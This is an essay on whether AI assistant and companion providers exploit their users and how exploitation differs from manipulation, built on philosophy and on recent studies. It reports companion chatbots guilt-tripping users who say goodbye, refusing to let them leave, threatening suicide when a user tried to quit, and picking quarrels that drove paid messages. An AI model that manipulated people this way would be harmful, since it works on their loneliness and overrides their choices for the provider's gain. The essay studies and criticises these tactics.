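# Exploitation by AI assistants, and how it differs from manipulation

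## What exploitation is, and how an AI assistant could exploit its users

To exploit someone, in the moral sense, is to take unfair advantage of them by using their vulnerability for one's own gain. Philosophers debate whether sweatshops exploit their workers, and whether sellers exploit their customers when they raise the price of generators after a natural disaster. Now that some people turn to chatbots for company and comfort, the companies that run the chatbots can also be accused of exploitation.

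The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives an example that shows what is odd about exploitation. A hiker lost in the desert without water meets someone who has a bottle to spare and wants $1,000 for it. She pays and survives. The seller didn't lie to her, threaten her or cause her to get lost. She values her life at far more than $1,000, so she comes out ahead, and so does the seller. Most people still say that the seller exploited her.

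If they are right, exploitation can happen without deception or coercion, and without leaving its victim any worse off than if the two had never met. The remaining objection is to the price, which the seller could charge only because the hiker needed water. Most philosophers think the deal is wrong because it is unfair in some way, but they don't agree on what makes a price unfair.

The word "exploit" can also be used without implying blame. A chess player who exploits a weak defence does nothing wrong, because looking for weaknesses is part of the game both players agreed to play. Engineers often use the word this way. In machine learning, to "exploit" is to rely on what a system has already learned instead of trying something new. The phrase "exploiting user feedback" in an internal document therefore doesn't prove that a company is exploiting its users.

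*Exploitation* (Vrousalis, 2017), a review of the philosophical literature, defines the moral sense of the term in a way that nearly every rival theory could accept: A exploits B if and only if A benefits from a social relationship with B by taking advantage of B. Almost any sale involves a benefit and a social relationship, so "taking advantage" is what distinguishes exploitation from ordinary exchange, and the theories disagree about what it means.

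### Harm, benefit and the two baselines

Some exploitation is plainly harmful. Slavery and coercive sex trafficking, for example, leave their victims far worse off than if they had never dealt with their exploiters. The hiker's case is one of mutually beneficial exploitation, in which both parties end up better off than if they had not dealt with each other, but the terms are still unfair.

Vrousalis gives a version with numbers. Two people live off common land and earn 5 units each. One of them fences the land and hires the other, who now does all the work. The owner gets 100 units and the worker gets 6. The worker agreed to the contract and gained a unit, but the arrangement still looks exploitative, especially since an equal split would have given each of them 53.

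Whether the worker lost anything depends on the baseline, the situation we compare the deal with. The worker gains 1 compared with no deal but loses 47 compared with the equal split. Likewise, the hiker is better off than if she had met nobody, but worse off than if she had met a seller who charged a fair price. People who argue about whether an exploited person was harmed are often using different baselines without noticing.

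The literature on AI can cause the same confusion. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm by comparison with a world without the AI companion and with a world where the companion is designed more responsibly. One of its examples is a companion that jealously discourages its user from seeing other people. That user might still be happier with the companion than without it. Knox and colleagues would count the user as harmed because a better design would not have discouraged them, but harmful exploitation requires that the user be worse off than with no dealing at all. A reader who sees that a companion "harms" its users needs to know which comparison the researchers made before drawing a conclusion about exploitation.

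A second distinction is between transactional and structural exploitation. Exploitation is transactional when a particular dealing is unfair, such as the hiker's purchase or a sweatshop's contract with a worker. It is structural when rules, markets or institutions systematically favour one group at another's expense, as Marx thought capitalism did and some feminist philosophers think traditional marriage does. The two can occur together, since an unjust system often leaves people desperate enough to accept unfair bargains. But they call for different evidence. The terms a company offers can show whether it overcharges lonely customers, but the whole market could reward firms for keeping people lonely even if no single firm's terms stood out.

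### Wrongs that need no gain

Exploiters benefit from what they do, which distinguishes exploitation from several wrongs that people often confuse with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with examples from the training of doctors. Senior staff who insult medical students abuse them, but nobody gains from it in any ordinary sense. A hospital that works its interns long hours for low pay does gain, so the interns can complain of exploitation.

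An employer who discriminates by turning an applicant away because of race likewise wrongs the applicant but takes nothing from them. Oppression, which deprives people of freedoms or opportunities they have a right to, may or may not profit anyone. Slavery was both oppression and exploitation. When American employers kept women out of law and medicine, many able women became schoolteachers, and society benefited from their work. That discrimination may have been exploitative even if nobody planned it that way.

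The contrast is useful for AI products because much of what goes wrong with them does not benefit the company. A chatbot that answers a grieving user cruelly or gives dangerous medical advice may do serious damage, and its maker may deserve blame for carelessness, but this is not exploitation unless the company gained from the user's weakness. A company can also use a pleasant, safe and popular product to take unfair advantage of the people who like it.

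### Assistants, companions and the companies behind them

AI assistants fall roughly into two groups. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, help with searching, writing, work and whatever else people ask of them. Companion products, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer a character to befriend, confide in or flirt with. The line between the groups is blurry, and Knox and colleagues sensibly define a companion by its use, as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designers intended. By that definition, the same assistant can help one customer with spreadsheets and be a companion to another.

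In either group, the party that might exploit the user is the provider, the company that deploys and controls the assistant and earns money from its use. "The assistant exploits its users" is shorthand for the provider using the assistant to exploit them and gaining from it.

An AI companion's user could be in a position like the hiker's. Suppose a man who lives alone talks to a companion every evening, feels better for it, and pays ten dollars a month. After a year, the provider moves the companion's memory of their conversations to a plan that costs forty. He understands the change and pays, because he would rather have the companion at forty dollars than go without it. Nobody has deceived him, and he still benefits.

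Unlike the hiker, the man can easily find rival products, which weakens the case for calling this exploitation, although none of them has the year of shared history. But the case is stronger if the provider has increased how much he needs its product, as it may have done, because the seller of water did not make the hiker thirsty.

Providers make money from such users in four main ways:

- **Subscriptions.** The user pays a regular fee for access or for better features. Character.AI made most of its revenue in 2025 from a plan at $9.99 a month, with extras such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.
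- **In-app purchases.** The user pays for single items or features inside the product, often in the middle of using it.
- **Advertising.** Other businesses pay to reach the user. OpenAI began to test advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for logged-in American adults on its free and cheapest plans, as it announced in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).
- **Data.** The provider uses what people disclose, for example to choose advertisements or to train later models.

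In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decided to study how companies that offer AI companions "monetize user engagement" (FTC, *Order to File a Special Report*, 2025). The order covers subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

Advertising in ChatGPT has grown fast. By the end of August 2026 it ran in more than 40 countries and was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which also reports more than a billion weekly users. The system picks an advertisement to suit the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, can draw on the person's wider use of ChatGPT. OpenAI says that it labels the advertisements, keeps them apart from the answers and gives advertisers no access to private conversations. These limits matter,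 but what a person confides to the assistant can still help to decide what advertisers try to sell them.

Many of these companies lose money, but they can still exploit their users. Vrousalis requires only that the exploiter benefit from the particular interaction, however briefly or trivially, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that someone who profits unfairly and then suffers unforeseen costs has still exploited. Character.AI, for example, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 to arrange a sale under a court's supervision (Character.AI Team, 2026, *An Update on Character.ai*). Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs. A firm in that position could still have taken unfair advantage of a subscriber months earlier.

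The free user who costs more to serve than he brings in is a harder case. The provider may gain his data or a larger audience to show to investors, or it may gain nothing and only hope to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same puzzle about a sweatshop owner who works his employees hard making a product that turns out to be worthless, and leaves open whether he has exploited them.

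### How many people turn to AI for company or support

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. Only 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4%, or some ten million people, use them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Both uses are more common among younger adults. Of those under 30, 20% use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

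Other surveys give much higher figures, largely because they measure something different. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a May 2026 survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". The label covers anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement. Only 20% of this group had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% for romantic chat. That 20% is a little over 5% of all American adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship.

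The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that 33% of 2,028 people surveyed in the UK had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) gives a figure of 31% for personal and emotional support. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second is a share of regular users of language models and includes people who ask for help with decisions.

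People's main reason for using a chatbot can differ from how they describe their relationship with it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. When asked to pick their main reason for using it, 11.8% chose companionship, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing their relationship with the chatbot in their own words. Some of that is surely role-play, but it suggests that surveys that ask people for their purpose will miss some who came for entertainment and became attached.

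Much of this happens in products that are not marketed as companions. In the Elon survey, 83% of the companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. An inquiry limited to companion apps would probably miss most of the people it should cover.

None of these figures measures how many people are exploited, or even how many are vulnerable. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked the companion users in its survey how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 36% said they would not miss it at all and 24% said they would miss it a lot. A provider has far more power over users who would miss it a lot than over those who would not miss it at all.

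### The questions to ask, in order

Someone who must judge whether a provider exploits its users has seven questions to work through.

1. Is the complaint really about exploitation, or is it about manipulation, that is, about trickery or pressure in how the provider influenced the user's choices?
2. What is the user's vulnerability, and does the provider's gain come from it?
3. Are the terms unfair?
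4. What difference does it make that the user agreed, and that the user benefits?
5. Must the provider have intended to take unfair advantage, or at least have been aware of it?
6. Does the wrong lie in this provider's dealings, or in the market around them?
7. What may the user, the provider or the state do about it?

The last question is separate from the rest because a deal can be wrong even if no one else should forbid it. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer distinguished the moral weight of exploitation, which is how wrong it is, from its moral force, which is what the parties or the state have reason to do about it.

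Philosophers disagree about which of the earlier questions must be answered "yes" for something to count as exploitation. Most think unfairness is necessary. Vrousalis instead requires domination, meaning that the exploiter uses power over another person to enrich himself, whether or not the split is unfair. Allen Buchanan includes harm in the definition, but Wertheimer does not, because of cases like the hiker's. Benjamin Ferguson thinks an unfair gain is not enough, because unfair deals are very common and often nobody can tell which side got too much. He also requires that the exploiter believes, or should have believed, that the gain wrongs the other party.

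These disagreements can decide whether a real case counts as exploitation. A provider's terms might be unfair even though its staff had no way of knowing it. If unfair gain is enough, the provider exploits its users. On Ferguson's account, it doesn't exploit them until its staff learn from its own research that the terms are unfair and carry on anyway.

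## Telling exploitation apart from manipulation

Victims of manipulation object to how someone influenced them, while victims of exploitation object to what someone gained from them and on what terms. People often make both complaints about AI companions at once. Much of the published evidence on these products concerns manipulation, so using it to judge whether a provider exploits its users requires knowing how the two wrongs are related.

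### What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which offers people reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves them no reasonable choice. Guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail are examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of what these have in common into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

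On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. The clearest case would be subliminal advertising, if it worked the way people imagine, because a message that nobody noticed would make them want a drink. But such a strict reading excludes nearly everything people call manipulation, since the target of a guilt trip still thinks about what to do. The account includes far too much if it is loosened to cover every influence other than an argument. *An Elusive Concept*, by the philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2025), gives the example of dressing smartly for a job interview. The candidate hopes to impress the interviewers without giving them a reason to be impressed, and nobody would normally call that manipulative.

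Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, take an especially influential middle course by defining manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, to manipulate someone is to influence their decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This definition covers an app that secretly times its notifications for the hour when a user tends to feel low, but not nagging, which is hard to miss. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at hidden influence, but a teenager who nags his parents for a phone isn't trying to hide anything.

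Trickery accounts treat manipulation as similar to lying, but they include tricking people into more than false beliefs. Robert Noggle, who defended an early version, held that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, emotions or attention fall short of the standards for them, for example by causing a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or a preoccupation with something that hardly matters. A chatbot that makes someone feel guilty for going to bed would be manipulative in this sense if there is nothing to feel guilty about. A friend who threatens to sulk unless she gets her way is harder to classify as manipulative on these accounts, because her threat may be sincere.

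Pressure accounts of manipulation begin with cases like one that Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe in their work on medical consent. A doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. Refusing would be awkward, but he could do it, so this is not coercion. Most philosophers who write about such pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

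One could combine the last two accounts and say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure, but that wouldn't explain why one word covers both. Noggle has since proposed that both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a mistaken belief or feeling, and pressure produces a choice against one's better judgement.

Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2025 book treats manipulation as a cluster concept. An influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles the clearest cases, and no single feature is necessary. The features include an intention to operate the person like a mechanism, getting into their head, exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects on them, and a departure from what people would expect in the situation. Cohen also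 denies that manipulation is typically bad, since much ordinary tact would count as manipulation.

With the cluster account, someone judging an AI product can record which features are present without first defining "manipulation". But the account provides no cut-off, so two people who agree on every feature can still disagree about whether a chatbot manipulated anyone.

### Whether manipulation needs intent

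Most of these definitions refer to intent. Susser and colleagues include it in theirs, trickery accounts usually refer to an attempt to mislead, and at least one pressure account requires the manipulator to apply pressure deliberately. On Cohen's account, intent is one feature among several, so an influence could be manipulative without it.

Other philosophers set a weaker requirement for manipulation. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that people aim to get their way and are reckless about how, even if they don't realize this about themselves. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who makes the relatives who neglect her feel guilty by giving them extravagant gifts. Joan seems to be manipulating them, although she doesn't consciously intend to.

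Suppose a company sets an algorithm to test thousands of messages and layouts and keep whatever holds users longest. The algorithm may settle on guilt trips that no employee wrote or has seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible verdicts. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, keep it and conclude that nobody manipulated the users, or say that the algorithm manipulates them only in a loose sense. Michael Klenk proposes that an influence is manipulative when whoever exerts it disregards whether it gives people good reasons to act. A related proposal is to judge the designers by whether they took enough care to avoid manipulative methods.

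The last two proposals suit commercial chatbots best. A provider that trains its product to hold people's attention, and never checks how the product does it, has made a choice it can be asked to justify. The question of intent also arises for exploitation, and the answer there may be different.

### How the two wrongs come apart

In an example from the encyclopedia's entry, Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving works on her feelings to stop her, perhaps by exaggerating how disappointed her sister would be. He is manipulating her, and he may be right to do it, though an honest way of helping would be better if he could find one. But he isn't exploiting her, because he takes nothing from her. Any peace of mind he gains is the ordinary benefit of helping a friend.

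Susser and colleagues argue that even purely well-meant manipulation does harm, because it damages people's decision-making even when the outcome is good. They imagine someone secretly steering a man towards better food and more exercise. He ends up healthier, but he no longer understands why he acts as he does. He can complain about this without claiming that anyone profited from it.

The opposite case requires an unusually honest provider. Suppose a widow has spent two years talking to a companion that imitates her late husband. The company trained it on his letters and recordings, and customers cannot move it to another service. The company then raises the price from $15 a month to $300. It tells her that its costs have not changed, but that it has studied customers in her position and found they will pay almost anything to avoid a second loss. It also tells her that the companion is a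 program that does not love her, and that she can cancel with one click. She reads the notice twice, thinks it over for a week, and pays.

Nobody tricked her, hid anything from her or hurried her. She understands her two options and has chosen the one she prefers, so she has made no mistake of the kind Noggle describes. If the company has wronged her, it has done so by setting the price too high, even though she understands what she is agreeing to.

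Every seller withholds goods from people who don't pay, so if the threat of losing the companion counted as manipulative pressure, as someone who favours a pressure account might argue, every shop would be manipulating its customers. This sale differs from ordinary ones in how badly she needs the product and how much the company charges for it. A claim of exploitation would rest on those facts.

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) draw a similar line in a formal model of how AI systems can help or wrong people. They treat deception, coercion, exploitation and unjustified paternalism as independent wrongs, although one interaction can involve several. They note that an offer can be exploitative even if the person who accepts it has full information. They distinguish paternalism from exploitation by whom the influence is meant to benefit, which is also the difference between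 Irving and the widow's provider.

### What disclosure can fix

The widow's case suggests a test, which is to ask how much of a user's complaint would remain if she had known everything relevant before she decided. That includes what the product is, how it tries to influence her, what it costs to run, what the provider earns from her and why it chose its terms. Most of a complaint about trickery should disappear, but a complaint about unfair terms should remain in full, just as an itemised bill would not have helped the hiker in the desert.

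Disclosure can improve terms indirectly. A user who learns that a rival charges a third as much may leave, and a provider that expects this may cut its price. But this only works for users who have an alternative, and the most vulnerable often don't.

Disclosure doesn't remove every kind of manipulation either. A guilt trip is still manipulative when it is done openly. Susser and colleagues warn that telling people that someone is manipulating them isn't enough to neutralise the effect, because they also need to understand who is doing it, how and why.

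American legislators favour much more limited disclosures than this. Karpas (2026) reports in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* that lawmakers in nearly every state have introduced chatbot safety bills in the past two years, hundreds in all. Most of the bills focus on transparency, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users already know this, and that knowing it doesn't change how their brains respond. If Luria is right, the reminders will do little about manipulation, and either way they don't address the terms.

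### When manipulation already means exploiting a weakness

Many definitions of manipulation already include exploitation, so this distinction may seem too neat. Susser and colleagues use the word "exploitation" itself. Joel Rudinow, in one of the earliest philosophical papers on the subject, defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Cohen's list also includes the exploitation of psychological vulnerabilities. If manipulating people means exploiting their weaknesses, then proving manipulation seems to prove exploitation as well.

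This argument confuses two ways of using a weakness. Someone can use it to influence a person, or can gain from it. Susser and colleagues describe the first, in which a manipulator uses a flaw in how people decide, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, to get a particular decision out of them. They find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers when it puts the healthier food at eye level, although the customers are the ones who benefit. Exploiting a bias in this way is closer to what a chess player does with a weak defence than to what the seller of water does to the hiker.

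The seller profits directly from the hiker's weakness, her thirst. Thirst doesn't impair her judgement, and the seller would profit just as much if she reasoned perfectly.

Susser and colleagues imagine banks that aim advertisements for high-interest loans at people who are desperate for money. Suppose that such a bank secretly times its advertisements for the hour when a borrower is most anxious, and charges her far more than the loan's cost and risk justify because nobody else will lend to her. The timing manipulates her by using her anxiety, while the price exploits her lack of alternatives. A low rate would remove the exploitation, but the hidden timing would still be manipulative. The bank would still be exploiting her if it stopped advertising and charged her the same high rate when she came in to ask for a loan.

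The distinction is harder to apply when the same weakness makes a user easier both to manipulate and to exploit. Loneliness can make a user more likely to give in when an AI companion pleads with them to stay, and it can also explain why they pay so much for its company. An app might also create the need it profits from, in which case there would be nothing to exploit without the manipulation. An investigator would still have to establish both, and would find the evidence for manipulation mostly in the conversations and the evidence for exploitation mostly in the financial records.

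The objection is right that a company manipulating its customers for profit will often be exploiting them too, since people who are tricked into a deal rarely get fair terms. Manipulation is therefore a good reason to look for exploitation, but confirming it still requires examining the terms.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The most detailed evidence of manipulation by companion apps comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They studied the moment when users say goodbye, because this clearly signals that they want to leave. Users said goodbye in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellness app Flourish and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with an older chatbot, Cleverbot. The share rose above half in the longest conversations.

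They then audited six popular apps. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand. The share of replies that were emotionally manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish.

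The study's most quoted figure, 37.4%, is the average of the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Because the users were simulated, the audit measures how the apps behave, not how often real people receive such replies. Still, a tactic that appears after four exchanges with a new user is probably part of an app's default behaviour, as De Freitas and colleagues argue.

Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a public purpose as well as to profit. It focuses on mental health, and it was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. De Freitas and colleagues take its record as support for their view that a company's aims shape how its app behaves. The record does show that a companion app can let people leave, but one app can't establish that the company's aims are the reason, since Flourish differs from the others in several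 ways at once.

To test whether the appeals work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either neutral good wishes or one of five appeals from the audit. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Those who received the neutral reply stayed 16 seconds on average, and all five appeals kept people longer.

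| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average stay after the goodbye | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | Mild manipulation, or neither |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | Manipulation; both, if the provider gains unfairly from the user's attachment |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | Manipulation |
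| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | Manipulation, unless there is something worth hearing |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | Manipulation; neither, in a role-play the user wanted |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Neither, if it is a simple error |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

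De Freitas and colleagues report that the appeals raised engagement "by up to 14×". This refers to the number of messages, which rose from an average of 0.23 after the neutral reply to 3.60 after the most effective appeal. The multiple is large because people who received the neutral reply hardly ever wrote again. The most effective appeal gained about 82 seconds of engagement.

People stayed out of curiosity when the companion hinted at something it hadn't told them, and some wrote more because the appeals made them angry. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the user had written again after an appeal. Users repeated that they wanted to leave in about three quarters of these and answered politely in 43%. Some seem to have stayed to avoid being rude to the companion.

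In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint of something untold worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated it. The pleading and the restraint made them much more inclined to give up the app, but the hint, which had been the most effective at keeping people, did not. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this tactic, but participants in the last experiment rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. It seems that people can recognise the tactic when they are shown it and asked about it, but mostly don't hold it against the company.

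Most of the appeals are manipulative on at least one of the philosophical accounts. "I need you" encourages the user to feel guilty about a harm that, as far as anyone knows, nobody will suffer, so it involves trickery as well as pressure. Hinting that there is something left to tell is a trick if nothing worth hearing follows, but it would be harmless if the companion had remembered a reminder the user asked for. A polite host might also say "You're leaving already?", so the phrase is hard to condemn on its own. A companion that ignores a goodbye may have failed to recognise it, though Klenk could still call this manipulation if the provider knew about the problem and didn't care.

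None of the tactics is exploitation by itself. The provider has to gain, which is often an easy condition to meet. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carry advertising, so extra minutes can bring in money, and every app except Flourish sold premium features. But the gain must also come from the user's vulnerability, and the terms must be unfair. An audit with a simulated user can't establish either condition. The tactic of hinting at something untold appeals to curiosity, which nearly everyone has and which gives an app little power over how well a user's life goes.

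The plea "I need you" is more likely to be both exploitation and manipulation, because it probably works better on people who are attached to their companion chatbot. It was among the least effective appeals in an experiment with people who had used the chatbot for 15 minutes, but De Freitas and colleagues allow that appeals to guilt could be stronger in longer and more intimate relationships. If a lonely subscriber stays up every night because of such pleas and pays for the messages, the provider is using his attachment both to influence him and to make money.

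The table omits exploitation without manipulation because a study of farewells can't detect it. An app could say goodbye to every user without manipulating them and still charge its most attached users an unfair price.

### Companions that resist a break-up

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (September 2026), Chen and Hiniker studied the kind of attached user whom the farewell experiments left out. They interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and 13 of them shared parts of their chat histories. Some of the companions ran on dedicated apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others on general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

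The companions ended nearly every message with another question, and some repeatedly asked whether the user really loved them. One woman had decided to delete her companion after her exams because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests and not their own.

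This definition covers the means of influence and the provider's gain, but not whether the terms are fair. A design that meets it is manipulation for the provider's benefit, but not necessarily exploitation. Two of the participants' stories show the difference.

When one participant wanted to leave a possessive companion on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself if she did. This frightened her enough to make her wary of trying another AI relationship. The threat was emotional blackmail, which falls under every account of manipulation that includes pressure. The case for calling it exploitation is much weaker. A user, not the company, had created the character and based it on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role. The company also seems to have gained nothing from scaring a customer away.

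A less dramatic case comes closer to exploitation. Another participant's companion would quarrel with her and angrily block her, and she had to make an effort to win it back. Her app gave her a limited number of free messages a day, which the quarrels quickly used up. Because she wanted to repair the relationship, she kept writing and paid for more messages. Whether this was exploitation still depends on whether the charge was unfair and, on some accounts, whether the company knew what was happening.

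Sixteen volunteers, a few of whom had posted publicly about their relationships, are not enough to establish how common any of this is. Chen and Hiniker write that AI companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but they studied conversations, which are weak evidence of what a company intended. De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether companies intended the appeals that companions make when users say goodbye. Those appeals could come from the developers' instructions to the model or emerge from its training, and the designers may not know how common the appeals are.

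### Convicting and acquitting on the wrong evidence

The common error is to treat evidence of manipulation as proof of exploitation. The research literature makes this easy to do. De Freitas and colleagues, for example, ask when persuasion crosses into exploitation, as if exploitation were just persuasion taken too far. They report that PolyBuzz answered 59% of farewells with emotional appeals. This figure doesn't show who the users are, what they need, what they give the company or whether that is too much, but a journalist might well cite it as proof that PolyBuzz exploits them.

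Overstating the charge can also weaken a good complaint. If critics call it exploitation when a free app guilt-trips someone into staying for another minute, the company can answer that the person lost very little. That may be a fair reply to the charge of exploitation, but it doesn't justify the guilt trip.

The reverse error is to find no manipulation and conclude that there is no exploitation. Providers have a reason to encourage this error, because it is cheaper to remove pleading from a chatbot's replies than to give up income from the customers who depend on it most. Flourish's record is good evidence of how it handles goodbyes, but it doesn't show whether Flourish otherwise treats users fairly, since the widow's provider could pass the same audit.

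The EU's AI Act avoids this error by banning certain manipulative techniques and certain kinds of exploitation separately. Even if an investigator finds nothing wrong in the transcripts, they still have to find out who depends on the product and how much the provider earns from that dependence.

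## Finding the vulnerability and tracing the provider's gain to it

A provider exploits its users only if it gains from their needs or weaknesses. Anyone judging a product therefore has to identify the vulnerability and then show that the provider makes money from it. An app may have lonely users without earning anything from their loneliness. A company may also earn a great deal from a weakness that nobody thought to look for.

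### Two accounts of using someone's vulnerability

The philosopher Allen Wood argues in *Exploitation* (1995) that to exploit people is to use them or their abilities by playing on some weakness of theirs. He thinks most people find this shameful to do and degrading to suffer, but he denies that it is unjust by definition. In *Unjust Exploitation* (2016), he calls exploitation unjust when it violates someone's rightful freedom, for example because an employer controls what a worker needs to live. On Wood's view, a company could exploit a lonely subscriber even if it charged a moderate price, because the objection is to its use of the subscriber's loneliness.

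Wood distinguishes the weakness an exploiter plays on from the thing the exploiter uses. In one example, a patriot learns that an official in a puppet government has a scandalous secret, and blackmails him into helping a plot against that government. The patriot plays on the official's fear of exposure and uses the official's position. A companion app might likewise play on a user's loneliness and use his income, or his attention, which the provider sells to advertisers. An investigator has to find both the weakness and the thing used, and connect them.

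The patriot may gain nothing for himself, and may even expect to die in the plot. Wood concludes that exploitation needn't be selfish. If he is right, a non-profit provider that played on people's loneliness to collect conversations for its research could be exploiting them too.

Robert Goodin, another philosopher, starts from a duty not to press an advantage where doing so is inappropriate. He argues that people may press their advantage in many dealings, and that exploitation consists in breaching this duty. He describes four situations where it applies: the other person has stopped competing for advantage, is no match for you, is unfit to compete at all, or has suffered a grave misfortune that gives you your advantage. The first fits AI companions well. Someone who treats a chatbot as a friend doesn't haggle with it and tells it things he would never tell a salesman, while the company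 that runs it is still trying to make money from him.

Goodin thinks that in all four situations we have a duty to protect people who are vulnerable to our choices, and that this duty grows with our power over their interests. He thinks a dependency is exploitable only if four conditions hold, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The relationship must be asymmetrical, the weaker party must need what the stronger one supplies, the weaker party must depend on that particular supplier for it, and the supplier must be free to withhold it.

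Attachment can leave a user with only one firm able to meet a need that many firms could have met before. Someone who downloads a companion app for the first time doesn't meet the third condition, because a dozen rivals would serve them equally well. The man whose companion's memory moved to a forty-dollar plan comes much closer, because no rival has his year of conversations.

Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, describes people stuck in a deep pit during mudslides. The mud threatens them whether or not anyone else is around. Once someone higher up has a rope, the people in the pit are also vulnerable to that person, who can decide whether to throw it. Likewise, a user's loneliness gives a provider power over him only when the provider controls something that would help and that the user can't easily get elsewhere.

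Goodin's duty applies whatever caused the vulnerability, and it requires people both to avoid taking unfair advantage and to stop others from doing so. A provider would have to watch how its advertisers use its users' troubles. Ferguson (2015), in *Exploitation and Disadvantage*, objects that such duties create moral hazards, which the disadvantaged can exploit. For instance, a user might spend recklessly on virtual gifts, knowing that the provider would then have to treat him leniently. This objection is much weaker when the provider helped cause the vulnerability.

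### What a provider finds and what its design produces

*Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) distinguishes three overlapping kinds of vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people, as all humans do. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. A family whose home has flooded is vulnerable for a few weeks if it has insurance and lives in a rich country, and perhaps permanently if neither is true. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive or unjust relationships, or from attempts to help that make things worse. For example, people with cognitive disabilities need carers, and some carers abuse them.

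Suppose a woman moves to a new city after a divorce and knows nobody there. Her need for company is inherent and her isolation is situational, and the provider of her companion app caused neither. If the app is designed to act hurt whenever she mentions a colleague, and she stops accepting invitations, the design has added a pathogenic vulnerability to the other two. Rogers and colleagues had care and public policy in mind, but the idea applies easily to a product that people turn to for help.

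Outsiders can't easily tell which kind they are looking at. If a single survey finds that heavy users of an app are lonelier than light users, the app may have isolated them, or lonely people may have used it more. To find out which, an investigator would need to follow the same people over time, or compare users who happened to receive different versions of the product. Providers routinely compare versions this way, though usually to measure how long people stay.

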